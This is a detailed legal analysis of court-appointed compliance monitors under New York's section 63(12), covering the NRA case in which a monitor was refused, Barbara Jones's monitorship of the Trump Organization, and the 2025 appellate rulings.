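Section 63(12) doesn't mention monitors, so a judge who appoints one needs another basis for doing so. One possibility is the end of the sentence on remedies, under which the court may award "the relief applied for or so much thereof as it may ...". The judge can therefore grant all or part of what the attorney general asked for, but this wording doesn't obviously let the attorney general ask for remedies that the sentence doesn't list.

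The better argument rests on the court's power to issue an injunction. An injunction is of little use if nobody can tell whether the company is obeying it, and a monitor can check. On this view, the power to appoint a monitor is part of the power to issue an injunction, so the legislature didn't need to list it separately. Engoron's order in the Trump case fits this argument well, because he appointed the monitor "for the purpose of ensuring compliance with this order".

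Some authority supports reading the statute this way. In the Trump University decision, the First Department said that section 63(12) specifies the relief the attorney general may seek, "including equitable relief". The United States Supreme Court held in *Porter v. Warner* (1946), which James's lawyers cited against Shake A Paw, that a court with equitable jurisdiction under a statute has all its usual equitable powers unless the statute takes some away. *Porter* interprets federal law, so New York's judges don't have to follow it, but its reasoning applies easily enough to a state statute.

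A company would reply that the legislature listed the remedies it wanted, including one as minor as cancelling a certificate, and could have listed monitors too. This is a respectable argument, but it is weakened by the fact that New York's courts also order disgorgement, which is not on the list. The company could still argue that disgorgement ends once the money is transferred, while a monitor may be in its offices for years. But that difference seems to bear more on when a judge should appoint a monitor than on whether a judge can.

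The Trump order is of limited help as a precedent. In the passage about the monitor, Engoron explained why oversight was prudent and how it differed from taking control, but the only authority he cited was a rule about receivers. He didn't identify a case or statute that lets a court appoint a monitor under section 63(12). His final judgment kept the monitor in place and added an independent director of compliance, as the New York Attorney General (2024) told the court in a later filing. At least one judge has therefore treated a monitor as available both during a case and at the end of it.

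The NRA sought an appellate ruling on monitors early in its own case, but the First Department declined to give one in *People v National Rifle Assn. of Am* (2023). Nobody had yet established that the NRA had done anything wrong, and the court cited the 2013 *Greenberg* decision for the rule that the trial court should consider equitable remedies first. It neither ruled out monitors nor approved them, and the claim before it arose under charity law.

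A judge probably can appoint a monitor to check compliance with an injunction under section 63(12). The appointment would be much harder to defend if there were no injunction to check, or if the monitor had authority over parts of the business unconnected to the violation. New York courts have said that a judge in equity must "go no further than absolutely necessary" to protect the complaining party, which is a reason to keep a monitor's task narrow even when the power to appoint one is clear.

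### Monitors, receivers and referees

Trump's lawyers called the proposed monitor a "nationalization" of the company. Engoron answered that they were confusing a monitor with a receiver, since "the former oversees, the latter controls". A monitor reads documents, asks questions and tells the court and the parties what she finds.

If a company had to get its monitor's consent before every major transaction, the monitor would have a veto, and the company could fairly argue that the monitor was in effect a receiver. Requiring the company only to tell the monitor in advance is safer. The monitor can then warn the judge, who decides whether to step in.

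A referee does part of the court's own work, such as hearing evidence on a particular issue or selling a property, whereas a monitor deals with the company's conduct outside the courtroom.

Some companies agree to a monitor in a settlement. That monitor may do the same job as one imposed over a company's objection, but the company's consent removes most of the argument about whether the court had power to make the appointment. A settlement can also go further than a contested order, since a company may accept wide-ranging oversight in return for a smaller payment or to end the lawsuit.

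### The rules on court appointees

The New York State Unified Court System's *Part 36. Appointments By The Court* sets detailed rules to stop judges from handing out paid appointments as favors. The rules apply to a specific list of appointees, including guardians, receivers and most referees. Monitors aren't on that list, or among the appointments listed in the NYS Office of Court Administration's guidance on the rules.

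So the rules probably don't apply to a monitor. The preamble says that nobody could foresee every situation and that merit should guide appointments, but those statements concern appointments made under the rules. The rules would apply if a court decided that a particular monitor was really a receiver. If it decided that she was closer to a special master (someone who helps a judge manage a complicated case), they still wouldn't apply, because they exclude special masters.

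This gives a judge more freedom in choosing a monitor. Under Part 36 the judge would normally have to choose from an official list, and could go outside it only by giving written reasons. An appointee generally can't take more than one appointment a year that is likely to pay over $15,000. Anyone who earns more than $125,000 from court appointments in one year can't take new ones the next, but may continue with the same case. Specialists who could monitor a large company would be unlikely to join such a list.

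But appointing a monitor outside Part 36 also removes some useful safeguards. Part 36 bars the appointment of judges' relatives, recent campaign officials and, for two years, former judges from the same area. It also limits fees to the fair value of the work. A judge who appoints a monitor outside these rules can include similar conditions in the order. It would be wise to do so, because the company usually pays for a monitor it didn't want. In the Trump case, Engoron asked both sides to suggest candidates.

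### Monitors in nursing homes

The attorney general's office has used monitors in nursing homes. Gibson Dunn's list of the office's work in 2025 includes settlements with nursing homes and home-care agencies over alleged staffing failures, neglect and underpaid workers. The firm expects healthcare cases to keep combining repayment with monitors, requirements on staffing and quality, and other long-term oversight.

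A monitor might suit a nursing home because an outsider can compare the number of nurses on a shift with the number the home promised, and can check whether residents are getting their medicine. If staff are neglecting residents now, repaying Medicaid for last year's poor care won't help those residents much, but a monitor can find out whether conditions are improving.

Like other settlements, though, these are better evidence of what the office will ask for than of what a judge can impose.

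### The refusal to appoint a monitor over the NRA

James sued the NRA over the misuse of charitable money, including spending on LaPierre's private flights and trips to the Bahamas, and at first asked the court to dissolve the organization. Cohen dismissed that request in March 2022, calling dissolution the last option, according to his decision on FindLaw. He let most of her other claims proceed under the laws on not-for-profit corporations, charitable trusts and the Executive Law. Two months later she filed an amended complaint asking for an independent compliance monitor who would report to her office and the court, City & State (2022) reported. In September 2022 Cohen said it was too early to rule out a monitor, according to Scharf (2022), in *NRA Can't Stop NY AG From Seeking Compliance Monitor*.

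In February 2024 a jury found against the NRA on most of the claims. Cohen then held a second trial, without a jury, on non-monetary remedies. *Judge bars former NRA CEO Wayne LaPierre from working for group* (Offenhartz, 2024) reports that an expert for the state testified that the NRA might backslide without a monitor and called its policy manual "a dumpster fire". LaPierre said a monitor would be like a knife through the organization's heart, because it would signal to prospective members and donors that the attorney general had the NRA under surveillance.

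Cohen refused to appoint the monitor on 29 July 2024. He ruled from the bench, and the text of his ruling is published in the Firearms Coalition's *The Full Transcript of the Final Day of the NRA Trial*, which describes it as an unedited transcript. The coalition's director, Jeff Knox, was on the NRA's board by then, but Offenhartz's Associated Press report quotes the same key passages, so there is little reason to doubt the text.

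Cohen decided not to appoint a monitor, although he spent much of the ruling on facts that seemed to support appointing one. NRA leaders had told people that the verdict vindicated them, which he called "simply false". The board had ignored warnings for years and attacked whistleblowers, and some of the people responsible still sat on important committees. But Cohen thought the decision depended on whether the violations were likely to happen again without a monitor, and he concluded that they probably weren't.

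Cohen gave several reasons in the ruling that AmmoLand reprints. The NRA had put capable people in charge of compliance, including a treasurer who had herself been a whistleblower. Its outside auditor had found that the earlier problems were resolved and that there were no new ones. Most of the violations involved personal spending, reimbursements and vendors, and he thought these violations were separate from the group's main activities and relatively simple to fix. Members and donors were also watching the finances closely by then. He found a return to the days of private jets "possible but not probable".

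Against that modest risk he set the cost. A monitor, he said, would be "time-consuming, disruptive" and expensive "without corresponding benefits".

Cohen was also worried about speech. The NRA is a political organization, often at odds with New York's elected officials, and the monitor would have reported to one of them. James had tried to keep sensitive subjects out of the monitor's remit, but Cohen still expected a "potentially speech-chilling governmental intrusion". He said that a monitor should be "the last resort, not the first". He counted the First Amendment concerns as one factor in his discretion and didn't hold that the amendment forbids monitors.

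Cohen sought a milder remedy. According to the ABA Journal's *NRA must hire court-approved compliance consultant*, the final judgment required the NRA to hire a court-approved consultant to advise it on complying with the judge's directives. It also changed how the group elects its board and barred anyone who had served on the audit committee between 2014 and 2022 from rejoining it. James called the judgment a victory, while the NRA's lawyers pointed out that she had won neither dissolution nor a monitor.

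The decision doesn't bind other judges, and Cohen described *Greenberg* as a case under "other statutes". But he took his test for an injunction from *Greenberg*, in which the attorney general had used section 63(12), and said the same common-sense principles applied to charities. A company fighting a monitor under section 63(12) would cite his ruling and try to show that it had already hired good compliance staff and fixed the problem.

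How well that works may depend on when the attorney general asks. Cohen ruled about four years after James sued the NRA, which by then could show him new officers and a clean letter from its auditor. Engoron ordered a monitor over the Trump Organization six weeks after she sued it.

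## The monitor over the Trump Organization

Letitia James sued the Trump Organization, Donald Trump, three of his children and two executives on 21 September 2022. Trump produced an annual Statement of Financial Condition, which listed his properties and their values, and used it with lenders and insurers. James alleged that the statements for 2011 to 2021 were fraudulent.

Three weeks later, before the defendants had answered the complaint, she asked for a preliminary injunction and a monitor. She was worried about new false statements and about assets leaving New York. Sisak (2022) reported in *‘No further fraud’* that the company had formed a new business just before the suit. The business, called Trump Organization II, was based outside the state.

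### The evidence in November 2022

Justice Arthur Engoron heard argument on 3 November and ruled the same day. A preliminary injunction did not require proof of every alleged fraud, so he picked the examples he found most compelling.

Trump had listed his Trump Tower apartment at 30,000 square feet, but it measured 10,996. He valued it at $80 million in 2011, $180 million in 2012 and $327 million in 2015. As of 2012, nobody had paid more than $88 million for any apartment in New York City. The record price in Trump Tower was $3,027 per square foot, which would make his apartment worth about $33 million at its real size. Allen Weisselberg, the company's former chief financial officer, testified that the valuation was too high by "give or take" $200 million.

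Another example was 12 apartments at Trump Park Avenue. They were rent-stabilized, which meant the owner couldn't evict the tenants to sell the apartments empty. An appraiser valued all 12 together at $750,000. Trump's statements for 2011 and 2012 listed them at $50 million, or about $4.2 million each instead of $62,500. His accountant testified to being "shocked by the size of the discrepancy".

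The floor area of an apartment and the existence of a rent-stabilized tenant are matters of fact. Trump's side emphasized that people can honestly disagree about what a building is worth, but an outsider with access to the floor plans and appraisals could have caught the mistakes about both facts. That is a reason to think a monitor might be useful.

Engoron also needed some reason to expect future trouble. He found misrepresentations in all 11 annual statements. Donald Trump Jr. had signed letters vouching for the statements as a trustee, then testified that he had "no real involvement" in preparing them. Engoron thought this cast serious doubt on any later statement for which Trump Jr. was responsible. Weisselberg had also told an insurer's underwriter that outside firms had set the property values, when the company had set them itself.

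### What the order required

The order had these main terms:

- The defendants had to give James and the court 14 days' written notice before selling or transferring any non-cash asset on Trump's 2021 statement.
- They had to tell the monitor at least 30 days in advance about any planned restructuring, and about plans to sell or refinance significant assets or dispose of significant liquidity.
- They had to give the monitor any financial statement or valuation that they provided to a lender, insurer or other financial institution. They also had to hand over any other document reasonably necessary to check it, unless it was privileged (a confidential communication with their lawyers, for example).
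- Within two weeks of the monitor's appointment, they had to describe the company's whole structure and everything it owned.
- If the monitor reasonably determined that they had violated the order, she had to report it immediately to James, the defendants and the court.
- The defendants had to pay the monitor, who would stay until the court ordered otherwise.

James had asked for more: a ban on disposing of material assets unless the court approved.

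Engoron wrote that a monitor would help ensure there was no further fraud, but the only conduct his order prohibited was disposing of assets without notice. It did not tell the defendants to stop issuing false financial statements, which were the central issue in the case. They only had to let the monitor see their financial disclosures, and the monitor's job was to read them and report. If the defendants had sent a bank a false statement and given the monitor a copy, they might well have violated section 63(12), but it is hard to see which term of the order they would have broken.

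Alina Habba, one of Trump's lawyers, called the ruling overbroad and unenforceable, and the defendants appealed. The appeals court refused to halt the monitor's installation during the appeal, according to JURIST's *NY appellate judge denies Trump request to stop installation of watchdog* (2022).

### The choice of Barbara Jones

Each side could propose up to three candidates for monitor. The New York Attorney General's Office (2022) wanted someone who had been a monitor or neutral arbiter in complicated financial matters, could judge whether a company was withholding information, and had forensic accountants available. It put Barbara Jones, a retired federal judge, first on its list. The others were Aaron Marcu, a lawyer who had monitored companies in federal cases, and Frances McLeod, whose firm runs and supports monitorships.

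Habba (2022) proposed two candidates on behalf of all the defendants, while reserving their right to appeal. They were Jones and Kelly Donovan, an investigator at the accounting firm KPMG who had once been in charge of criminal justice at the attorney general's office. Engoron appointed Jones on 14 November, a day before the two sides were due to comment on each other's candidates.

Jones had prosecuted organized crime before she became a judge, and had often done this kind of work since leaving the bench in 2013. She decided disciplinary cases for the Teamsters union and reviewed the documents that federal agents seized from Michael Cohen, Trump's former lawyer. She also checked whether the cable company Charter was keeping promises it had made to get a merger approved. Some of those promises were technical, so she worked with engineers to test the company's figures for internet traffic.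 She similarly hired outside accountants at the Trump Organization.

The defendants had proposed Jones themselves, which would have weakened any later claim that the court had given them a hostile monitor. Their say in the choice also makes the case a less typical example of a monitor imposed on a company, although Engoron ordered the monitorship itself over the company's objection.

Law&Crime's *Judge Instructs Court Monitor Overseeing Trump Organization* (2022) describes a second, more detailed order that Engoron issued on 17 November. It extended Jones's review to financial disclosures made to anyone, including tax authorities. The defendants had five days to answer her requests for documents. In any month when they expected no restructuring or major sale, they had to state that under oath. Jones had to report any "unusual", suspicious or fraudulent activity immediately, but she was not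 to monitor the company's normal, day-to-day operations. The order also let her speak privately with the judge or either side.

### How the monitoring worked

Jones first had to find out which entities made up the Trump Organization. The company told her it had never compiled a full list. The lists it then produced left some entities out and contradicted each other, as Jones (2024) reported to the court. She eventually counted 521 entities, all held in a single trust. The company dissolved 106 of them during the first 14 months because they no longer had any business purpose. Of the remaining 415, only 70 were operating businesses that earned revenue.

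In April 2023 the monitor set a threshold for what was important enough for the company to report to her. For example, it was to report transfers out of the trust of more than $5 million.

After that the work was fairly routine. The company sent Jones documents it had given to lenders, insurers or tax authorities. Her team compared them with earlier versions and supporting records, and asked about anything missing or inconsistent. If the answer wasn't clear, they met with the company, and Jones then reported to Engoron. By January 2024 they had read more than 3,000 documents, including over 200 bank statements.

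In her first three reports, all short, she said the defendants were complying. In August 2023 she reported gaps for the first time, such as debts missing from information sent to lenders. By November the company had fixed these to her satisfaction, but she had found two new problems (Jones, 2023). The company had not promptly shown her the tax returns of six entities, which it acknowledged was an oversight. And her team had learned of three transfers from the trust, totaling about $40 million, only by going through the bank statements.

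Jones complained that she had to find the transfers herself, but she did not call them improper. She confirmed that $29 million had gone to Trump to pay taxes, and the company said the rest was for insurance premiums and a lawyers' escrow account connected with E. Jean Carroll's lawsuit against him.

### What Jones reported and what the company disputed

The January 2024 report came just before Engoron was due to give his decision after the trial. He had asked for it. Jones wrote that the company had been cooperative, but that its disclosures included omissions, inconsistencies and errors. The defendants' lawyers replied three days later with a long and angry letter. These were some of the main disagreements:

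| What Jones reported | What the defendants' lawyers answered |
|---|---|
| In 10 instances, a certificate of accuracy that a lender required was incomplete or missing | A handful lacked a line for a handwritten signature, and no lender had complained |
| Loans between Trump and his own companies, from $9 million to over $100 million, were missing from a list of liabilities sent to lenders | Each loan is a debt for one part of the group and an asset for another, so they cancel out |
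| The 2024 budget for the building at 40 Wall Street overstated income by about $1.16 million | This was a copying error in a spreadsheet |
| Income statements for some golf courses left out depreciation or put it at zero | They went to a finance company that dealt with mowers and tractors and only needed to know about cash flow |
| The company had said that a $48 million loan listed in earlier disclosures never existed | It had said only that nothing was outstanding on the loan |
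| The company had not told her about large cash transfers | Her rule was unclear, and the transfers were in bank statements that the company gave her |

The lawyers had a point about several of these. Loans within a group cancel out in the group's combined accounts, though a bank lending against one building might still want to know that the building's owner also owed Trump tens of millions of dollars. Jones's November report gives the company some support on the transfers, because she wrote that she had "now clarified" that it must report all transfers above $5 million. Her January report also wrongly described the full $40 million as sent to Trump, although in November she had put his share at $29 million.

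The company did accept that the budget for 40 Wall Street was wrong. It had also stopped sending lenders the Statement of Financial Condition and instead sent a list of major properties and debts, without any values. Some of its loan agreements still called for statements that fairly presented Trump's finances, but Jones knew of no lender that had objected.

More broadly, the lawyers argued that none of Jones's reports identified any fraud. Chris Kise, who represented Trump, had already told Law&Crime that the November report mentioned no fraud "because none exists". Jones explained that she could only assess the information the company gave her, not investigate its operations independently, so she was "not in a position to conclude whether fraudulent activity occurred".

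Her silence about fraud is therefore weak evidence that there was none. It is still some evidence, because Engoron had ordered her to report anything suspicious immediately, and she would presumably have done so if her team had found another apartment listed at three times its real size.

The defendants' lawyers said their clients had by then paid Jones more than $2.6 million, about $186,000 a month. They accused her of exaggerating small mistakes so that Engoron would keep her on. They pointed out that her earlier reports had praised the company's cooperation and had not warned that misstatements "may continue to occur."

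Any paid monitor who advises a judge on whether monitoring is still needed has a conflict of interest. The defendants' lawyers offered no evidence that the conflict had influenced Jones, beyond the timing and tone of her report. But they had little chance to test her findings, because they could respond only in writing and could not question her under oath. They had asked in November 2023 to call her as a trial witness, and Engoron refused, according to Just Security's list of the case's filings.

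### The extension in 2024

In September 2023 Engoron ruled for James on part of her claim without a trial and ordered the dissolution of some of Trump's companies. *Trump Organization monitor flags errors and financial misstatements ahead of ruling* (Charalambous, 2024) notes that he justified that order partly with one of Jones's reports. Monitoring had begun as a temporary precaution, but in his final decision on 16 February 2024 Engoron used it in place of the much harsher remedy of dissolution. Reuters' *Trump hit with $354.9 million penalty, 3-year ban* reports that he thought a monitor and a compliance director would make dissolution unnecessary.

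In that decision Engoron (2024) kept Jones in place for at least three more years and added an independent director of compliance. The company would now need Jones's approval before it sent any financial disclosure to a third party, according to Just Security, and she had 30 days to tell Engoron what further authority she needed.

The budget for 40 Wall Street shows why he might have wanted prior approval. The company sent it to the lender in late December 2023, Jones asked about it on 12 January, and the company confirmed four days later that it contained a mistake. Under the 2022 orders, Jones could get an error corrected but couldn't stop it from reaching the lender. Prior approval allowed her to do that, but it also gave her a veto, which made her role somewhat more like a receiver's.

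Engoron set out Jones's enlarged role in another order on 21 March. Fox News reported that the company had to give her its bank statements every month and advance notice of transfers, and that she would report every quarter. In 2022 Engoron had excluded day-to-day business from her duties. In a passage quoted by Raw Story, he now required the company to give her enough information to assess the daily work of its accounting, finance and compliance staff. He also reserved the power to make the company adopt her recommendations. *Judge in Trump's civil fraud trial imposes monitor* (Katersky and Charalambous, 2024) adds that the company could not escape the order by restructuring.

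Four days later the New York Appellate Division (2024) suspended much of the judgment while Trump appealed. It paused the bans on Trump and his sons running New York companies, and it agreed to pause collection of the money once he posted a $175 million bond. It refused to pause the monitorship or the appointment of a compliance director.

In March 2024 Weisselberg pleaded guilty to perjury for lying under oath about the Trump Tower apartment. The criminal case cited emails that James's lawyers couldn't find among the documents the company had given them. On 4 April the New York Attorney General's Office (2024) asked Engoron to have Jones find out whether the company had withheld the emails, and if so why, and report within two weeks. It also asked him to confirm that she could still speak privately with each side.

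Morian (2024), writing for Weisselberg, called the request "extraordinary and wholly improper". It would have turned a monitor of the company's current finances into an investigator of its conduct in the lawsuit. Another, practical objection is that a company will probably be less open with a monitor who may gather evidence for the other side. Just Security's list includes the state's reply on 9 April but no ruling on the request.

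After about 19 months as monitor, Jones gave a much more favorable assessment. She had interviewed finance, legal and compliance staff across the business, and concluded that the company's controls over its current financial reporting were adequate, according to Law&Crime's *'A thorough understanding'* (2024). An outside auditor that had once found "significant deficiencies" was also more positive. The company agreed to improve how it checked some disclosures to third parties, and Jones suggested that an accounting firm serve as compliance director. However, NOTUS noticed in a footnote to one of her 2024 reports that the company had decided not to replace Weisselberg as chief financial officer.

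### Whether the monitorship is still running

The monitorship is probably still running in December 2026. Engoron extended it for "no less than three years", and three years have not passed. The First Department threw out the money award in 2025 but left in place the orders on how the business must operate. There seems to be no public report of a court ending the monitorship early. Very little public information is available about what Jones has done since 2024, so this conclusion is based more on the orders' terms than on direct evidence that she is still working.

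The minimum term ends on 16 February 2027 if it began with Engoron's decision, or on 21 March 2027 if it began with the later order. The monitorship could continue past either date, because "no less than" sets only a minimum and the original order kept the monitor in place until the court ordered otherwise. The company's safest course would be to ask the trial court to end the monitorship. James could ask for more time, but she would have to explain why, given that Jones found the company's controls adequate in 2024.

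Engoron won't make that decision, because he has retired, according to CBS News' *The most famous judge in America, for a while* (2026). Another trial judge now has the case and was still ruling on requests in 2026, as Law360's *NY AG Must Preserve Cohen Docs In Trump's Civil Fraud Case* reports. The monitorship could also end sooner if Trump wins his pending appeal at the Court of Appeals outright, because there would be no judgment left for a monitor to enforce.

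### Did the monitor make a difference?

Jones found things in bank statements that the company had not told her about, including the cash transfers. A large insurance premium on another statement led her to ask what the company had told its insurance broker, and the company's lawyers said it had given the broker nothing new. She would have missed the transfers if she had relied on what the company chose to send her, and Engoron's later order for monthly bank statements suggests that he reached the same conclusion.

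She also got the company to change some of its practices. After she raised the missing certificates, it began to provide them. It added loans it had left out, made its 2024 budget for 40 Wall Street more realistic about management fees, and agreed to correct the budget's arithmetic. These improvements were modest. The errors she quantified were mostly under $2 million, while the company had once overstated the value of a single apartment by about $200 million.

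It is much harder to say whether Jones prevented any fraud. The fraud in the case was in the Statements of Financial Condition, which the company stopped sending to lenders once James sued. During Jones's first 14 months, the company took out no major loans, made no significant property purchases and submitted no property valuations to lenders, so she had few chances to catch another inflated valuation. Perhaps the company avoided such dealings because a monitor was watching, but a pending lawsuit, a trial and constant press coverage would have made most companies cautious anyway.

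The same doubt applies to the later improvement in the company's controls. Jones recommended changes and then saw improvement, as one would expect if the monitoring worked. But in the same period the company also lost at trial, its longtime finance chief went to jail and its auditor criticized its controls. Any of these might have led to better bookkeeping.

There is also no normal error rate to compare with. Jones's team reviewed 422 documents related to financial disclosures, and the defendants' lawyers counted 15 problems in her January report. Dividing one number by the other wouldn't give a reliable error rate, because Jones presented her findings as examples rather than a complete list. Even with a complete count, someone would need to do the same review at a similar private property company, with hundreds of entities and no monitor. The defendants' accounting expert argued that a business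 of this size will always make some arithmetic mistakes, which is surely true, but nobody has measured how many.

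## The appeals in the Trump case and what they leave of the statute

Trump, his company and the other defendants appealed Justice Arthur Engoron's final judgment to the First Department. On 21 August 2025, a panel of five judges struck out his entire monetary award but left the rest of the judgment in place, including the monitor. No majority agreed on the reasons. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the judges' separate opinions ran to 323 pages.

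No appeals court ruled on whether Engoron was right to appoint a monitor before trial. The 2025 lead opinion records that the defendants did not appeal the 2022 order, so they seem to have dropped their appeal. The 2025 decision therefore concerns the monitor only as a final remedy, after Engoron had found the defendants liable.

### The three opinions

Justice Peter Moulton, joined by Presiding Justice Dianne Renwick, would have upheld everything except the monetary award and the fines Engoron had imposed on the defendants' lawyers. He accepted that the attorney general must show a "public nexus", or connection to the public interest, before she uses section 63(12). He found that connection in the state's interest in an honest marketplace. He argued that if the government could not intervene in a deal whose parties were satisfied, there would be no antitrust law and no Securities and Exchange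 Commission. A misled lender may find it too expensive to sue, or may be profiting from the arrangement while other people bear the risk. His example was the market in mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 crisis.

Moulton agreed with Engoron that the documents proved the fraud claim without a trial. He also thought the trial had proved James's other six claims, which alleged illegality and rested on crimes that require intent to defraud, such as issuing false financial statements. Moulton conceded that some of Engoron's reasoning about property values was wrong. But an appeals court reviewing a trial without a jury can weigh the evidence for itself, and he thought the evidence was ample.

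Justice John Higgitt, joined by Justice Llinét Rosado, agreed that James had the power to sue. He called her use of the statute unprecedented, but found nothing in its text or history that limited it to consumers or to conduct of a particular reach. He added that large and sophisticated businesses are best placed to damage a market.

Higgitt disagreed with Moulton about the evidence. He thought Engoron had settled factual disputes that he should have left for trial. One was over the value of Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida. From 2014 to 2021 Trump's statements valued it at between $347 million and $739 million, while the county assessed it for tax at between $18 million and $27.6 million. A broker testifying for the defense put it at $655 million in 2011 and said it had about 12 potential buyers in the world. Moulton gave the broker's opinion no weight because it ignored deed restrictions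 on the property's use. Higgitt thought James's lawyers should have to challenge it by cross-examining the broker or calling their own expert.

Higgitt and Rosado would have ordered a new, narrower trial. The Trump Organization had signed an agreement that paused the six-year time limit, which let James bring claims dating back to 13 July 2014. Higgitt read the First Department's 2023 ruling in the same case to mean that the limit ran from the date a loan closed, so claims over loans that closed before 13 July 2014 were too late. Moulton thought each false annual statement was a new violation, however old the loan. The disagreement would probably matter less under a law with recurring deadlines, because each missed deadline is plainly a separate breach.

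Justice David Friedman would have dismissed the case. The New York State Bar Association quotes his description of the loans as deals between "highly sophisticated parties" that had no effect on any public market and were "complete successes". He saw no public interest in unwinding them. He also thought James had failed to prove her claims, and would have required clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases.

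Friedman suspected that James had singled Trump out for his politics, and pointed to what she had said about him during her own campaign. Moulton agreed that one could question those remarks. But he noted that the First Department had already rejected the argument and that the defendants hadn't raised it in this appeal.

### Why Moulton called the award an excessive fine

Engoron had ordered the defendants to give up about $363.9 million in gains, plus $100.7 million in interest up to judgment. Interest continued to build up, and Peltz and Sisak (2025), in *New York appeals court says Trump may have exaggerated his wealth*, put the total at $515 million by the time of the appeal decision. The gains came from four sources:

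| Source of the gain | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lower interest rates on loans | $168.0 million |
| Sale of the lease on the Old Post Office hotel in Washington | $134.9 million |
| Sale of the license for the Ferry Point golf course in New York | $60.0 million |
| Severance pay to Weisselberg | $1.0 million |

The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines. Disgorgement isn't usually called a fine, so Moulton had to decide whether this award was one. He relied on two United States Supreme Court decisions about federal securities cases. In *Kokesh* (2017), the justices treated disgorgement as a penalty. In *Liu* (2020), they said it was not punitive if it kept to traditional limits, such as returning the money to victims. Engoron's award departed from those limits because the money would have gone to the state and because several defendants were each liable for the whole of certain sums. Moulton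 concluded that the award was a fine.

A fine is excessive if it is "grossly disproportional to the gravity of the defendant's offense", a test the Supreme Court set in 1998. Moulton rejected the claim that nobody was harmed. A bank charges interest partly to cover the risk that a borrower won't repay, and a Deutsche Bank executive had testified that getting the principal back did not show the bank had been properly paid for its risk. But Moulton thought this harm was nowhere near serious enough to justify an award of nearly half a billion dollars.

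He also found that much of the sum had little to do with the fraud. James had abandoned her claim over the golf license by failing to answer the argument that it was too late. The profit on the hotel lease came partly from the false statements, which helped secure the construction loan, and partly from the company's legitimate skill in developing and running hotels, and James had not separated the two.

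If other judges follow Moulton, almost any disgorgement paid to the state in a case without victims could count as a fine. The attorney general could still win a moderate award carefully tied to the violation. Making that connection is easier in a loan case, where she can compare two interest rates, than in a case against a company that broke a reporting rule and can't be shown to have earned anything by it. The ruling would not protect such a company from an injunction.

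### What the judges said about the monitor

Besides requiring a monitor and a compliance director, Engoron had barred Trump and his companies for three years from borrowing from banks registered in New York. He had also barred Trump, Weisselberg and Jeffrey McConney, the company's former controller, from running New York companies for three years, and Trump's two oldest sons for two years. He had permanently barred Weisselberg and McConney from managing a New York company's finances.

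Moulton approved all of this. He applied the *Greenberg* test for an injunction and reviewed Engoron's orders only for abuse of discretion. He noted that the false statements had continued for years and that Trump still saw nothing wrong with them at trial. He also cited earlier matters involving Trump University, Trump's charitable foundation, his inauguration committee and the company's tax fraud convictions. He relied as well on Jones's finding that the company lacked sufficient internal controls, which she reported before her more favorable assessment.

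He wrote of the monitoring that "its intrusiveness is its strength". He expected it to deter other companies too, since most would not want an outsider reporting on them to a judge, especially at their own expense. He was much more favorable to monitors than Justice Joel Cohen had been in the NRA case, where Cohen counted cost and disruption as reasons to refuse one.

Moulton's point about cost is also hard to reconcile with his reasons for striking out the award. He struck it out partly because payments meant to deter are punitive, but praised the monitor partly because paying for her was a deterrent. He could answer that her fees pay for supervision and don't go to the state. But a company that objected to a monitor could still argue that the judge should consider only whether that company needs watching, not whether a monitor would deter others.

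He treated monitoring as injunctive relief, which the statute expressly allows, and so did not look for a separate power to appoint a monitor. That supports the view that the power to grant an injunction includes the power to appoint a monitor, but he didn't discuss the objection that the legislature left monitors off its list of remedies.

Higgitt found that the case needed a new trial and wrote that "we reach no other issue", so he did not say whether the monitor was justified. Ordering a new trial would have vacated the judgment that kept her in place. He did note that the 2022 order had prohibited only the disposal of assets. Friedman would have dismissed the case, which would also have ended the monitorship.

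### A binding order without a majority

Two judges wanted to uphold most of the judgment, two wanted a new trial and one wanted to dismiss. An order needs three votes, so the court could have been left without a result. Higgitt and Rosado, who wanted a new trial, therefore joined Moulton's order, though not his reasons, "for the sole purpose of ensuring finality". Both sides could then appeal to the Court of Appeals. The compromise threw out the disgorgement order of nearly $500 million (ABA Journal, *Compromise decision in Trump civil case tosses nearly $500M disgorgement order*).

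The order binds the parties as a unanimous one would. In later cases, though, trial judges have to follow only the legal rulings that a majority supported, and these are fewer than the order suggests.

| Point | Judges in favor | Weight in a later case |
|---|---|---|
| The attorney general may sue over private deals even if no party to them complained | 4 | Binding on trial courts in Manhattan |
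| She must prove only that her account is more likely true than not | 4, two of them more tentatively | Strong |
| Engoron was right to find fraud without a trial | 2 (3 disagreed) | Very little |
| Claims over statements used for older loans were in time | 2 (3 disagreed) | Very little |
| The award was an excessive fine | 2 | Persuasive only |
| The monitor and the bans were justified | 2 | Persuasive only |

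NYSBA lists the power to sue as the only issue on which a majority of the judges agreed. According to Moulton's opinion, the judges also agreed on some smaller points, including that Engoron should not have fined Trump's lawyers for repeating their arguments.

Summaries of the case often obscure how the judges split. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *People of the State of New York v. Trump*, for instance, says the court found the penalty unconstitutionally excessive, when only two judges adopted that reasoning. The order affirms that the defendants committed fraud, but three of the five judges thought James had not yet proved it, as Law&Crime pointed out. A lawyer who cites the case as appellate approval of a monitor can accurately claim the support of only two judges.

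Higgitt's opinion also discusses how much repetition section 63(12) requires. Although the statute sets no minimum, he wrote that "some numerical threshold" appears to be necessary. He cited a 2001 decision that conduct can be "repeated" if it affects numerous people. He contrasted this with a 1980 case about a landlord who kept the deposits of 280 students under identical leases, in which the Third Department refused to count a single act affecting many people at once. That court was applying an earlier version of the statute, and another department later criticized the decision. The passage had two votes and did not settle the question, so the attorney general would still be safer with several separate violations than with one that reached a large audience.

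### The case before the Court of Appeals

Trump announced a "total victory" after the First Department's ruling, while James pledged to appeal and stressed that the court had affirmed the finding of fraud, News From The States reported. The Court of Appeals had not ruled by early December 2026 and does not seem to have announced a date for oral argument.

Trump's lawyers say the state has used section 63(12) only against fraud or illegality that deceived and harmed consumers on a wide scale. They argue that none of the four lenders or insurers complained of an injury. According to Simpson, they also say that the company paid everything it owed on time or early, and that the lenders and insurers made well over $100 million in profits. They call the case politically motivated.

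The claim about history is partly right. Higgitt and Moulton accepted that earlier cases mostly protected consumers or investors, and Higgitt found little precedent for a suit over loans to a company like Trump's. But he also cited cases brought on behalf of tenants, patients, employees and jobseekers, as well as cases about fraud on businesses. The statute's text is a bigger problem for Trump, because it doesn't mention consumers or require harm.

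James answers that she is enforcing the state's own law, not suing on the banks' behalf, so it doesn't matter whether they wanted her to sue. The First Department accepted this argument in 2023 and again in 2025. To show injury, she can point to the extra interest the banks would have charged if they had known the truth. That is a real loss on paper, though it is hard to measure and the banks have not asked for it.

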